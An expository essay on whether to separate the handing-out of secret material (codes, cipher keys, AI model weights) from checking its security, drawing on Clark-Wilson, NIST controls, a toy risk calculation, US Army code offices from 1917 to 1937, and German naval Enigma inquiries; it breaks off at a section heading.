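# Separating the distribution of secret material from the checking of its security

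## The two duties and the reasons for separating them

Secret material is anything whose value depends on few people having it. The classic examples are military code books and cipher keys. Others are the winning pieces in a prize game, software that a company restricts to a few users, and the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. One job is to keep secret material and hand it out to the people who need it, and another is to judge whether it is strong enough and well enough guarded. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person or office can both do it and approve or conceal it. Armies, companies and AI developers have differed over whether to divide these two jobs this way.

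In a school, for example, the caretaker is the custodian of the master keys, keeping them in a locked cabinet and answering for every copy. The deputy head is the distributor, who decides which teachers get a key and issues it. Once a year a school governor counts the keys against the register and pays a locksmith to try the doors. The governor and the locksmith are checkers because they judge whether the material is strong or well guarded. In a small school the caretaker may well issue the keys too, which does little harm. But if the caretaker also does the annual count, others will learn of a missing key only if the caretaker chooses to report it.

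### Three kinds of checking

The locksmith is carrying out a strength test, an attempt to break the secret system or find flaws in it. A cryptographer who tries to solve his own army's code is doing the same. Strength testers need the design of the lock or the rules of the cipher, and some samples to work on. They often don't need the live key, since they are testing whether an outsider could break the system without it.

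The governor's count is a custody audit, an inspection of how the custodian and distributor store, issue, count and destroy the material. An auditor needs to see the register, the access logs and the inside of the cabinet, but has no reason to read the code book or borrow a key. An auditor who only counts the material will not detect that someone has photographed a code book and put it back.

AI developers also have to arrange model evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator has to run the model or have someone run it, but the developer can allow this without handing over the weights. Evaluators vary a good deal in how much access they have to a model's internals. A model evaluation is not an audit of how the developer guards the weights, because an evaluator can question a model at length without learning which employees can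 copy the weights.

Anyone who calls for an independent checker therefore needs to specify the check, because some checks reveal more of the secret than others. An outsider can audit custody while seeing almost none of the secret. A strength test may expose the whole design, and the deepest forms of model evaluation give the checker nearly full possession of the model.

### The formal rules

The best-known formal statement of the principle is in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, a 1987 paper by David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that work on data security had concentrated on confidentiality, which the military wanted, and neglected integrity, which businesses need. Integrity here means that the data are valid and nobody has corrupted them by fraud or error.

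In Clark and Wilson's scheme, users can change trusted data only by running approved procedures, such as a bookkeeping program that makes both halves of a double entry or neither. Before anyone uses a procedure, someone has to certify that it leaves the data in a valid state. The separation rule is that whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. Without the rule, a clerk who could both certify and run the program that pays suppliers might approve a version that sends a little of each payment to the clerk's own account, and nobody else would have a reason to look.

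The paper attracted enough interest that 38 security researchers, system designers, managers and consultants met in October 1987 to test the model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, eds., 1989) includes two applications of the principle. In purchasing, four different people should submit the requisition, cut the purchase order, receive the goods and authorise payment. In computing, the programmer of an application should not use it in production. The participants thought "certification" was probably a misnomer. They also noted that certifying is generally much harder than enforcing. A computer can refuse an unauthorised user every time, but deciding that a procedure is sound takes judgement, so the model keeps its certification rules to a minimum.

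Clark and Wilson's rules can be too strict for a working business. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used security product for financial transactions and found that it did not satisfy the rules, although it followed a sensible policy that included separation of duty. They also gave a commercial example of "dynamic" separation, in which a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. A clerk may prepare one payment and approve another, but may not do both for the same payment. This is often the only workable form for a small office, because it does not require a full-time checker.

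Applying the rule to secret material raises a larger difficulty. Clark and Wilson were concerned with fraud and error, and a payments program is no less valuable after a second person inspects it, but letting a second person read a code book makes it slightly less safe. Their rule is a good reason to have an independent checker, but it doesn't help in deciding how much of the secret the checker should see.

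For US government systems, the corresponding text is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to set people's access rights to enforce the separation. Its stated aim is to address abuse of authorised privileges and to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". For example, NIST specifies that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. An administrator with both powers could grant himself access to a file, copy it, remove the access and delete the log entry. NIST also warns organisations to consider all their systems when they set the policy, since two permissions that are harmless on separate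 systems may together violate it. A minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 did not list AC-5 among its changes.

csf.tools' *03.01.04* reproduces a requirement for outside organisations that handle sensitive federal information to divide support functions, including assessments and quality assurance, among different people. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* lists testing and provisioning among the functions for different individuals, which is close to separating the checker from the distributor. For cryptographic keys, the Cloud Security Alliance guidance in csf.tools' *CEK-02* recommends that people who manage keys should not have access to the data that the keys protect.

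In all of these standards, the auditor usually works from logs or records. An organisation can satisfy AC-5 without giving the auditor a copy of anything secret.

### Dual control

People often confuse separation of duties with dual control, a rule that two people must act together to reach the material. In the PCI Security Standards Council's glossary for the payment card industry, *dual control* means that both parties are equally responsible for physically protecting the material, such as a cryptographic key, and no single person can access or use it. The US military's version is two-person integrity. *Two-Person Integrity* describes a system in which two authorised people stay present and the safe has two combination locks.

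Dual control and separation of duties differ in what the two people do. Under dual control, they perform the same act at the same time, as when two bank officers turn two keys in one vault door. Under separation, they perform different acts, usually at different times. For example, one issues the keys and the other inspects the register. Each arrangement addresses a risk that the other does not. Two officers who always open the safe together may spend years guarding a cipher that an enemy can already read, because neither has the job of testing it. An independent auditor, however, does not stop a lone custodian from opening the safe at night. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US banking regulator, distinguishes the two arrangements in its bank examination manual. The contents list of a later edition has separate entries for segregation of duties and joint custody. Other sources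 use the terms more loosely. The Cloud Security Alliance guidance, for example, describes separation of duties as two or more individuals controlling a single process, which is dual control.

NIST's *split knowledge* entry describes a key split into components that individually reveal nothing about the original key. Separate people hold the components and combine them to recreate the key. This is stricter than requiring two officers to open a vault together, since both may read the code book once the door is open. The PCI Security Standards Council requires split knowledge when people generate, carry, load, store or retrieve keys by hand.

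### Arguments for separating and for combining

The simplest reason to separate the duties is that people are unreliable judges of their own work. A distributor who also does the checking has to report his own failures, and may prefer not to. Even an honest distributor is likely to miss a mistake, because he will probably check the work under the same wrong assumption that caused it. Bank examiners use the same reasoning. According to the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), when two or more people or departments take part in a transaction, the work of one serves as proof of the accuracy of the other's, and fraud becomes considerably less likely.

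Theft also becomes harder, because a thief who cannot hide the loss alone has to recruit the person who would otherwise discover it. This is risky, since that person may refuse and report the approach. The protection is weaker where the two are close friends, or where both answer to a superior who can pressure them. NIST suggests that organisations using dual authorisation rotate the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and rotating auditors seems sensible for the same reason.

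The strongest consideration against separating the duties is probably competence. Someone who issues a cipher every day learns which shortcuts its users take and which phrases they send in the same form each morning. Someone who breaks ciphers knows what an enemy could do with those habits. If the two work in one office, a weakness found on Monday can lead to new keys by Friday. Otherwise, the finding has to be sent between offices as a memorandum, and the people who made the cipher may not believe it.

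Combining the duties also keeps the number of holders down. NIST's principle of least privilege, AC-6, allows people only the access they need for their assigned tasks, and one of its optional enhancements prohibits privileged access by anyone outside the organisation. (Contractors and guest researchers can count as insiders if the organisation gives them equivalent status.) NIST notes elsewhere in the catalogue that an organisation can directly protect information only while it stays inside the organisation's own system. Once the information leaves, the organisation must rely on inspections, tests and agreements with the recipient. A checker who takes away a copy becomes another custodian, and someone must then check that custodian's security too.

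AC-5 and AC-6 conflict only when records are not enough for a good check and the checker needs the material itself, as in most of the hard cases.

The remaining argument for combining the duties is that an office that makes, issues and tests a code has nobody else to blame when the code fails. Two offices can each assume that the other has checked it. Clear written duties reduce this temptation but do not remove it. Approval by a second party can also cause delays, and NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorisation where public safety or the environment calls for an immediate response.

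### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each party holding a copy of the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. A separate party watching a holder notices a leak 80% of the time, but a holder never notices or reports its own leak. The parties do not collude. The last column gives the chance that at least one leak goes unnoticed.

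| Arrangement | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of an unnoticed leak |
|---|---|---|
| (a) One party holds the secret and checks itself | 1% | 1% |
| (b) A separate checker sees only records | 1% | 0.2% |
| (c) A separate checker gets a copy, and nobody watches the checker | 1.99% | about 1.2% |
| (d) A separate checker gets a copy, and both holders are watched | 1.99% | about 0.4% |

In (b) there is still one holder, and the watcher misses one leak in five, so the unnoticed risk is 1% × 0.2 = 0.2%. In (c) there are two holders, and the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The custodian's unnoticed risk is still 0.2% a year, but nobody notices the checker's leaks, so the checker's unnoticed risk is the full 1%. The combined unnoticed risk is 1 − (0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.2%. In (d) each holder has an unnoticed risk of 0.2%, so the combined risk is 1 − 0.998²,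 or about 0.4%.

On these assumptions, arrangement (c) is worse on both measures than having no separate checker. Even with a better watcher, the risk of an unnoticed leak is higher in (c) than in (a) unless the watcher notices every leak, because nobody watches the checker's own copy. Arrangement (d) has a lower risk of unnoticed leaks than (a) if the watchers catch roughly half of all leaks or more.

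The value of that improvement depends on what people can do about a leak once they notice it. An army that learns of a stolen key can issue a new one, so the thief can't read later messages, but a developer that learns of stolen model weights cannot make the thief's copy stop working. If a noticed leak does as much damage as an unnoticed one, (d) is twice as risky as (a). With the figures above, (d) is better than (a) only if noticing a leak cuts the damage to less than about 38% of what it would otherwise have been. Arrangement (b) is never worse than (a), whatever that percentage is.

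The calculation is crude. It gives every party the same 1% risk, although a small outside checker may guard a copy much less well than a large custodian, or better. It treats leaks as independent, although two parties using the same faulty software could lose the secret together. People may also leak less when they know they are being watched, and a large organisation with internal auditors will catch some of its own leaks, so (a) looks worse here than it often is.

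The most serious omission is the benefit of a checker who knows more. An enemy can solve a flawed code without a leak, and a checker who sees only the custodian's records will not find the flaw. Moving from (b) to (d) adds about one percentage point to the yearly chance of a leak. If every loss counts equally, the move is worthwhile whenever access to the copy lets the checker remove flaws that would have given an enemy more than about a 1% chance of breaking in each year. Further testing may not reduce the risk that much for a cipher that many experts have already attacked, but the reduction could be many times larger for a new code that nobody outside the issuing office has tried to solve.

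## How the US Army moved its codes from three offices to one, 1917 to 1937

Between 1917 and 1937 the US Army put one chief in charge of code duties that it had previously split among three offices. A code replaces whole words and phrases, so three letters might mean "send ammunition", while a cipher replaces or rearranges single letters. Compilers chose the words for a code book and assigned a group of letters or figures to each. Distributors printed the books, stored them, issued them to units and accounted for every copy. Solvers broke foreign codes and used the same skill to look for flaws in American ones.

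The Army tried several combinations of these duties within a few years, and some of its officers wrote down their reasons for the merger.

### The field codes in France

When the first American units reached France in the summer of 1917, they had three authorised ways to keep messages secret. William Friedman, who helped to solve German codes at the American headquarters in France and later became the Army's leading codebreaker, assessed them in *American Army Field Codes in the American Expeditionary Forces* (Friedman, 1942). He thought all three were poor choices for use at the front. The War Department Telegraph Code suited office correspondence but not fighting units, the principles of the Army's cipher disk went back to about 1500, and the Playfair cipher, which the Army had copied from the British, offered very little security.

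In December 1917 the Signal Corps, which ran the Army's telephones, telegraphs and radios, set up a Code Compilation Section of five men at general headquarters. The section's head, Howard Barnes, had been a code clerk in the State Department. The intelligence staff at the same headquarters had a separate section for solving German codes, so the compilers and the solvers answered to different chiefs.

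The compilers' first product was the American Trench Code, a pocket book of some 1,600 words and phrases. It was a one-part code, meaning that the words and their three-letter groups ran in parallel alphabetical order, so a single list served for both writing and reading messages. Such codes are weak because a solver who works out one group knows roughly where in the dictionary its neighbours lie. To make up for this, the clerk then replaced each letter of the finished groups using a scrambled alphabet on a card. Headquarters meant to change the card often, so that an enemy who captured a book would still have to solve the alphabet.

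The section printed 1,000 copies of the Trench Code and 3,000 of a smaller Front Line Code, which had about 500 words and was for use with the same cards. The compilers had wanted to send the Trench Code to companies in the line, but it went no further forward than regimental headquarters for fear that it would be captured.

### Testing the Trench Code

J. Rives Childs, a lieutenant in the code-solving section, tested the Trench Code on 44 specially prepared messages. He recovered the scrambled alphabet in about ten hours and dated his report 17 May 1918. Friedman could not find out whether the intelligence staff had ordered the test or the Chief Signal Officer had requested it.

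Friedman concluded from remarks in the report that Childs had the code book and knew how the second step worked. Childs only had to work out the alphabet on the card. A code group that begins and ends with the same letter still does so after the card has changed both letters. Childs looked in the book for a letter of the alphabet whose code group had that form. He found only one, the group for H, and could start filling in the card from there. Friedman estimated that the work might have taken ten days without the book.

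Giving Childs the code book made the test hard but fair, because an army that issues a code to its regiments has to assume that the enemy will eventually capture a copy. The cards were supposed to protect the messages after that happened, but judging by Childs's result, they would have done so for less than a day.

The Signal Corps had printed the code and issued some copies before the test, but Friedman doubted that anyone had used it except in training. The Army therefore wasted a thousand books but probably exposed few real messages, if any.

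In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run the code-solving section in Washington during the war, published a more dramatic version of the story in *The American Black Chamber*. He wrote that a young officer intercepted real American radio messages and found in them the plan for the attack on the St Mihiel salient. Friedman showed that this could not be right, because nobody had transmitted the 44 messages and Childs had reported in May, four months before the attack.

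In his official report on the section, Barnes blamed the failure on the code's simplicity but did not explain how anyone had discovered the failure. Friedman had to find Childs's report in the wartime files. Barnes may only have been brief, but when a tester works for someone else, the code's maker does not control the record of the test.

### The Potomac Code

The Signal Corps then dropped both the Trench Code and its cards. In June 1918 it issued the Potomac Code, the first of a series named after rivers and lakes. This was a two-part code. Its code groups were in random order, so the book needed one list for writing messages and another for reading them. The clerk no longer had to carry out a second step. The Signal Corps gave 2,000 copies to the intelligence staff, which was to distribute them.

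With the new Potomac code, the Army relied less on a cipher and more on the distribution of new codebooks. Anyone who captured a book could immediately read every message sent in that code, so headquarters planned to replace it every two to four weeks and kept a complete edition in reserve in case a copy went missing. Barnes argued that clerks under shellfire and gas should not have to encode each message and then encipher it when compilers in the quiet of the rear could do the extra work.

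Within a few weeks of Childs's report, the Army had changed both the code and the way it issued codes. Having two offices does not seem to have slowed the response, probably because both were at the same headquarters during a war.

This time the Army tested the code before bringing it into general use, which it planned to do on 15 July. On 13 June Major Frank Moorman, who headed the American code-solving section, sent 41 encoded messages, without the code book, to British codebreakers in London and at the British headquarters in France. Neither office had solved them by the end of the month. Major Hay in London reported that his staff had not been able "even to get any light". Captain Hitchings, in France, thought the code far sounder than the one the Germans were using, although he sent a list of possible attacks. Moorman's own staff found it harder than any German code but by no means unsolvable.

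Nobody can rank the two codes from these tests alone, because Childs had the codebook and the British did not. An enemy listening to several divisions would also have collected far more than 41 messages. But the British test shows that an outside checker may need to see very little. The codebreakers could attack the system without a copy of it, and they had no stake in the reputation of the American Signal Corps. According to Friedman, the British and French had decided by November to adopt the American type of field code, which suggests that the praise was sincere.

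In France, the Signal Corps made the codes, and the intelligence staff both tested and distributed them. This was good enough for testing the codes' strength, since the testers had not made them, but it would have been a poor arrangement for auditing custody of the codebooks, because the intelligence staff would have been checking its own distribution.

### Three offices in Washington

During the war, Military Intelligence in Washington both made and solved codes. Army regulations made the Chief Signal Officer responsible for compiling codes, but by 1917 his office was doing very little of this work. When word came that the Germans had copies of the War Department Telegraph Code, Military Intelligence's code-solving section, MI-8, began to compile new codes. It produced several, including pocket codes for secret agents.

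MI-8 also tested other people's systems. When the United States entered the war, the Army's official cipher was the cipher disk with a long running key, and the Army's experts believed that nobody could break it. By November 1917 MI-8 had shown that it was easy to break. The makers' confidence was a poor guide to the cipher's security, as it was again with German and British naval ciphers in the Second World War.

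In 1919 Brigadier General Churchill, the director of Military Intelligence, wrote that the section had examined scores of systems that others called invulnerable and had rejected them as insecure. He was asking for $100,000 a year to keep the section running in peacetime, so he had a strong reason to make its record sound impressive. The failure of the cipher disk is better evidence, because the Army was relying on the disk.

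After the war the Army divided the work among three offices. *Memorandum for the Executive Officer* (1939), a review of the Chief Signal Officer's responsibility for codes, describes an agreement reached in October 1920. The Signal Corps would compile codes under the supervision of Military Intelligence, which had to approve each one before publication. The Signal Corps would then give the finished codes to the Adjutant General, the officer in charge of the Army's records and correspondence, to distribute. His office also printed the codes and accounted for the copies. Military Intelligence continued to solve foreign codes.

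On paper, this put the maker, the checker and the distributor under different chiefs. The officers who drew up the agreement also saw that making and solving codes take the same skill. The Signal Corps was to prefer code makers who could also solve codes, since they were best qualified to devise systems that others would find hard to solve. It was also to teach its officers the basic principles of code solving, to impress on them why they had to use codes properly.

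The arrangement then decayed, largely for lack of money. Military Intelligence had moved its solvers to a private house in New York to hide them, and Yardley ran the bureau there. The State Department shared the cost. Funding fell from a planned $100,000 a year to $25,000 by 1929. That paid for six people, and more than a third of the payroll went to Yardley. The bureau sent in occasional translations of Japanese and a few Mexican diplomatic messages, and it did no research.

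During the 1920s the Signal Corps could afford only one cryptanalyst, Friedman, and a typist. He began with contract work on a staff code and several field codes, and at the end of 1921 the Secretary of War approved a permanent post for him. In 1929 an officer on the intelligence staff described him as the only technical expert in the Army.

Military Intelligence still had the authority to approve Friedman's codes, but it seems to have had no one on its staff who could test them. Yardley's bureau might have tried, although it was in another city and had given up research. The Army had kept the duties separate but let the checking office lose its skill, so approval may have been little more than a formality.

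### The argument for one agency

Major O. S. Albright, a Signal Corps officer serving on the intelligence staff, proposed merging the work. He concluded that the New York bureau was doing the wrong job, because its translations mainly interested the State Department, whereas the Army needed the bureau in peacetime to do research and train specialists for war. He found little or no training there, and most of the employees were too old to be of much use in wartime.

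On 4 April 1929 his study went to the Chief of Staff, signed by Colonel Stanley Ford, the head of Military Intelligence. Ford's signature makes the study more persuasive than most proposals of its kind, because he was asking to give up part of his own office's work, but its author came from the branch that would gain.

The study argued that compiling codes, solving them, intercepting messages and detecting secret inks were so closely related that one agency should organise them all. Dividing them between Military Intelligence and the Signal Corps made it hard to train people for war. Albright also thought that solving codes was operational work, which did not belong in the General Staff. The Army had put it there hastily during the war and never reconsidered. Under his proposal, Military Intelligence would keep general supervision of the work but no longer do it.

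Lieutenant Colonel W. K. Wilson, who dealt with war plans and training on the same staff, had written a supporting memorandum on 18 March. He argued on technical grounds for joining the two kinds of work. Compilers and solvers apply similar principles, he wrote, so anyone in either job has to be expert in both. He added that compilers need to know what enemy codes look like, because American codes should not resemble them.

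Wilson's best evidence came from joint exercises with the Navy. In New England, Military Intelligence had to borrow Friedman from the Signal Corps, and he did what he could with three officers gathered for the exercise. In the Panama Canal and Hawaiian exercises, the Army intercepted enemy messages but did not try to solve those in code or cipher, because it had nobody there who could. Military Intelligence also had to borrow Friedman to train its reserve officers, because it had no expert of its own.

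This is a strong case for training more people but a weaker one for merging the offices. The Army could have hired another expert for Military Intelligence and kept the work divided. But it had money for only one expert, so it made sense to put the students in that expert's office.

Neither Albright's study nor Wilson's memorandum considers who would test the Army's own codes after the merger. Under the 1920 agreement, an outside office had to approve them. After 1929 Military Intelligence still supervised the preparation of codes, but its code-solving work had moved to Friedman's staff, who compiled them. Friedman's staff were therefore the people most likely to find their own mistakes.

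The other divisions of the General Staff and the Chief Signal Officer agreed to the change, and the Army approved it in April 1929. Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State, then learned of the New York bureau and ordered his department to withdraw its money. His decision closed the bureau, but the Army had already chosen to move the work.

Yardley refused a temporary job with the new service and published his book instead. The book disclosed some of the government's most secret work, including its success in reading Japanese messages. A merger would not have stopped him, because he would still have known the secrets. Still, the bureau had worked for years with hardly any supervision from Washington, which is a risk when a checker knows as much as Yardley did.

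### When distribution moved

These rules were in Army Regulation 105-5, which set out the Chief Signal Officer's duties, and in earlier regulations. *Memorandum for the Executive Officer* quotes the successive texts except for a change in August 1934, which the table adds.

| Date | Duties of the Chief Signal Officer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Prepare, distribute and revise the War Department Telegraph Code | Chief Signal Officer |
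| 1913 | Prepare and revise the Telegraph Code | Adjutant General |
| 1926 | Prepare and revise the Telegraph Code and other codes and ciphers that the Army required | Adjutant General |
| May 1929 | Prepare and revise all Army codes and ciphers; in wartime, also intercept enemy messages, locate enemy radio stations, solve enemy codes and run a secret-ink laboratory | Adjutant General |
| August 1934 | As in 1929, with printing, storage, accounting and distribution added | Chief Signal Officer |
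| July 1937 | Prepare, publish, revise, store, account for and distribute all codes and ciphers; wartime duties as in 1929 | Chief Signal Officer |

The Army had therefore combined the duties of making and distributing codes before the 1930s. The Chief Signal Officer did both from 1901 until the Army separated them in 1913.

Accounts differ on the date of the later transfer. At least one wartime account dates it to 1929, together with the transfer of code solving. The *Memorandum* identifies the July 1937 text as the first in this period to include storage, accounting and distribution.

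The 1929 date is wrong, because the 1929 text does not mention these duties and the *Memorandum* itself quotes a letter of 22 April 1930 in which the Adjutant General noted that his office still printed, distributed and accounted for codes. The 1937 date is too late, because by August 1935 the Signal Corps had a small section for "registered publications", the Army's term for code books and similar items that it tracked copy by copy. In February 1936 Major W. S. Rumbough of the Signal Corps dated the transfer to a change in the regulation on 21 August 1934. The duties probably moved in 1934, and the 1937 text probably restated an arrangement about three years old.

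Albright had objected to spreading the work over three offices, but his study recommended changes to only two of them. The changes gave the Signal Corps the job of solving enemy codes and left the Adjutant General's duties alone. For five years after the "merger", the Adjutant General's office still issued and counted the code books. Under the policy of April 1930, the Adjutant General was to hold one edition of each secret code ready for immediate issue, while the Chief Signal Officer held two more in reserve.

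### Inside the single agency

The War Department said it created the new organisation, the Signal Intelligence Service, for efficiency. The service's first task was to train people for war. In April 1930 it hired three junior cryptanalysts, and it soon had seven people on a payroll of $16,640.

This saved the Army very little. In 1929 it had contributed $10,000 to the New York bureau and paid about $7,000 for Friedman and his typist, about $17,000 in all. It now spent nearly as much on one office, and the State Department's $15,000 was no longer available. But the Army gained a group of young specialists whom Friedman could teach every day, and the old bureau had offered nothing similar.

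The staff did become more skilled. In 1940, after almost two years of work, the service solved the Japanese diplomatic cipher machine that Americans called Purple. The service's leaders also argued that continuous work on foreign codes kept the Army from a false sense of security about its own. That is plausible, since people who break codes learn which mistakes make them breakable. But the success against Purple doesn't show that the staff tested the Army's own codes as hard as they attacked foreign ones, or that they would have been as quick to admit a failure.

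The staff's position worsened in 1934, when the Signal Corps took on storing, issuing and accounting for codes without any money to hire more people. In 1936 Rumbough reported that the staff could not keep up with compiling, proofreading, storage, distribution, accounting, testing cipher machines and teaching, let alone do real research on foreign codes. The merger was supposed to make better use of rare experts, but it had them proofreading and counting books. The Signal Corps had asked for four more employees, and Military Intelligence had promised to support the request at a budget hearing but did not send anyone.

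The small staff also left one junior employee responsible for both keeping the registered publications and doing part of the security checking. In August 1935 one section handled registered publications and communications security, which includes looking for careless or risky use of one's own codes. The section had one junior cryptanalyst and some help from a clerk.

That month Friedman proposed expanding the service from seven civilians to 21 and dividing these jobs. A cryptographic section would make codes, a cryptanalytic section would solve foreign ones, and a communications security section would analyse the Army's own messages for weaknesses. Another section would store, issue and account for the books. He argued mainly from the need for trained staff and better careers, not for independent checks. The plan would still have restored some separation between distributing the books and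 checking security, but it allowed for only one captain and listed him under both the security section and the section that held the books.

Units in the field also combined these duties. Under the War Department's *Signal Corps Field Manual* (1940), a unit's signal officer was responsible for preparing, storing, accounting for and distributing codes and ciphers. He also supervised whatever signal intelligence work affected his unit. This helped a commander who needed a replacement code quickly, because he had one officer to ask. But the same officer kept the count that would show whether he had lost a book.

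By about 1944 the agency had grown large enough to divide the work again. The routing slips that clerks used to pass papers around its headquarters list an Intelligence Division for foreign codes and a Security Division for protecting American ones, as well as separate branches for cryptographic material and communications security. This suggests that experts can share a headquarters without each of them making, issuing and checking the same code. However, the list does not prove that one office tested another's work, and all of the offices were under a single commander.

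That kind of division keeps the competence that Albright and Wilson wanted, and it gives an employee who finds a flaw some distance from the person who made it. It protects the employee less if the commander doesn't want to hear about the flaw. In September 1945 the Army put the whole agency under Military Intelligence, the office that had given up its codebreakers in 1929.

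## German and British naval ciphers in the Second World War

In the Second World War, one service in the German navy both issued its ciphers and judged whether an enemy was reading them, much as the US Army had combined its code duties in the 1930s. Britain divided this work between the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy and produced and issued its code books, and the Government Code and Cypher School at Bletchley Park, which broke foreign codes and advised on the security of the navy's own. Both navies lost secrets on a large scale. The British read German naval signals for much of the war, and the Germans did not accept that they could. The Germans read the main Allied convoy cipher for nearly sixteen months, although British and American officers suspected for most of that time that it was weak.

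### Daily keys

Enigma was a cipher machine with a typewriter keyboard. Each keystroke sent a current through a plugboard and several wired wheels, which turned as the operator typed, so the same letter could come out differently each time. An enemy might capture a machine, so secrecy depended on the daily key, which told the operator which wheels to use, in what order and position, and which letters to join by cable on the plugboard. The naval communications service printed these settings in key lists, usually covering a month, and sent them to ships and shore stations in advance. Each message also had its own starting position for the wheels, which the sender disguised and included in the message as an "indicator" for the recipient.

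Anyone who captured a key list could read the traffic until the list expired. According to The Few Good Men's *The Enigma Typewriter*, a post on a gaming forum, the British took the June 1941 settings from the weather ship München in May and the July settings from two more ships in June. By September they were reading U-boat signals about 41 hours after transmission.

### Three German inquiries

Early in September 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, saw that convoys were evading his patrol lines and asked the Naval War Staff whether someone had broken the cipher. According to the Naval Submarine League, the staff replied on 19 September that this did "not come into question", but also authorised extra security measures and began a full investigation. Because the staff had already given its answer, its investigation was unlikely to overturn it. In the same month the British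 ambushed three U-boats off Cape Verde, but the navy's experts persuaded Dönitz that Enigma was safe. In 1942 the navy added a fourth wheel to the U-boats' machines, which kept the British from reading U-boat signals for most of that year.

Dönitz's doubts returned in the spring of 1943. By then the German navy's code-breakers were reading Allied estimates of where the U-boats were. On 27 April one estimate placed five of them around a point in the Atlantic where boats had been taking on supplies and had sent no radio signals for several days. Direction finding, which locates a ship from its transmissions, could not easily explain the estimate, and Dönitz noted that this was disquieting. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, he could not always reconcile his worries with the reassurances of Maertens, the head of naval communications. A few days later, partly for reasons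 unrelated to ciphers, he sent Maertens to run a shipyard and replaced him with Captain Ludwig Stummel. Stummel came from the same service, so the office that issued the keys continued to judge their security.

Stronger evidence arrived in August. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article for the US National Security Agency based largely on post-war interrogations, a German review of the U-boats' meetings at sea found that Allied forces had turned up at every one for part of that month. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, also passed on a warning from its best agent in Washington that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders. U-boat command logged the warning, but little action followed, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007).

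The German naval command preferred to blame radar and treason. It conceded that an enemy had almost certainly read the U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943, but concluded that this was possible only if someone had captured or betrayed all the key material. It therefore gave an officer on each boat a codeword that altered the printed settings, so that a stolen list was useless by itself. The codeword made work harder for the British, but it could not stop an enemy who recovered the settings from the messages themselves.

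The third inquiry followed the Allied sinking of the submarine U-IT 22 and the tanker Brake around a meeting point in the Indian Ocean in March 1944. The navy gave each U-boat its own special settings, and in the same year it told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Frowein, a code-breaker, had worked in the section for Russian systems, according to an interrogation by TICOM (1945), the Allied programme that collected the papers of German code-breaking offices and questioned their staff. His analysis took three or four months and showed that an enemy who could guess 50 letters of a message's plain text could work out the key. Frowein received a decoration and the navy ordered changes to the wheels, but Meyer thought the changes came too late.

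In *Search for Security*, the historian Ratcliff studied several of the surviving naval investigations. She found that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider fairly obvious signs that the Allies were reading Enigma. They blamed agents and, above all, superior Allied radar and location technology. Their mistake is easier to understand because Allied radar really was finding U-boats, and because the Allies usually sent an aircraft to "sight" a submarine before using a decrypted message to attack it. The investigators could nearly always find another explanation, and they had good reason to want one.

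### Whether a separate checker would have saved Enigma

Frowein's result is the best evidence for separation. He was a code-breaker, and he found in a few months what the issuing service had missed for years. The navy had other people with his skills. In the winter of 1943–44, about 250 staff were trying to reconstruct a new British cipher system, and they were already too few for that work. Moving them to test Enigma would have meant reading fewer convoy signals, and a commander who believed that Enigma was safe had little reason to accept that loss.

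Some German army code-breakers worried about Enigma, and in 1939 they found proof that Poland had been reading it, including decrypted German messages. They decided that enciphering each message's setting twice was a weakness. In 1940 the Germans changed the indicator system and raised the plugboard connections from six pairs to ten. These changes were useful, but the evidence behind them was hardly shared. The army officer who held the Polish documents was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, a senior code-breaker at the armed forces high command, and never let him see them. According to Meyer, the naval command apparently did not know of the Polish success, although he also records that naval representatives attended some interrogations of Polish prisoners in 1943. The high command's cipher office never heard of the Abwehr's warning from Washington, because a Führer directive of 1940 restricted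 the sharing of secrets. An independent naval checker would have faced the same restrictions.

Some experts outside the navy would not have given a better answer either. Fenner had helped to develop Enigma's plugboard, and even after the war he was unwilling to state as a fact that the Poles had broken the machine. The senior German cryptographers still thought it unbreakable. They also used its supposed strength to excuse their failure to break Typex, the British cipher machine. If they had admitted that someone had solved Enigma, they would have had to admit that Typex might be solvable too. A checker who breaks codes for a living can therefore have a reputation to protect, even if someone else issued the keys.

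In 1944 the German army's code-breakers examined the navy's Enigma procedures and called them "totally inadequate from the point of view of security". But the army's own messages were not safe either. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages in March 1944 and solved the keys for 30% of the army's and 62% of the air force's. The army's lower figure may be partly due to its suspicious code-breakers, but tighter discipline among its operators could also explain it.

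Until very late in the war, Germany also had no body that could see all the evidence. General Gimmler, whose task was to co-ordinate security studies across the armed forces, held conferences between November 1944 and January 1945. Participants worried that the Enigma machine had not changed during the war. One improvement, a wheel whose turning points the operator could alter, had been ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. A factory had nearly finished 12,000 of these wheels when the war ended.

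A separate checker would probably have helped only if the checker had a code-breaker's skill, access to the Polish papers and the Abwehr's warning, and a commander willing to spend money acting on the findings. Separation alone would have provided none of these, but it would have taken the inquiry away from the people with the most to lose from it.

### How the Germans read Naval Cypher No. 3

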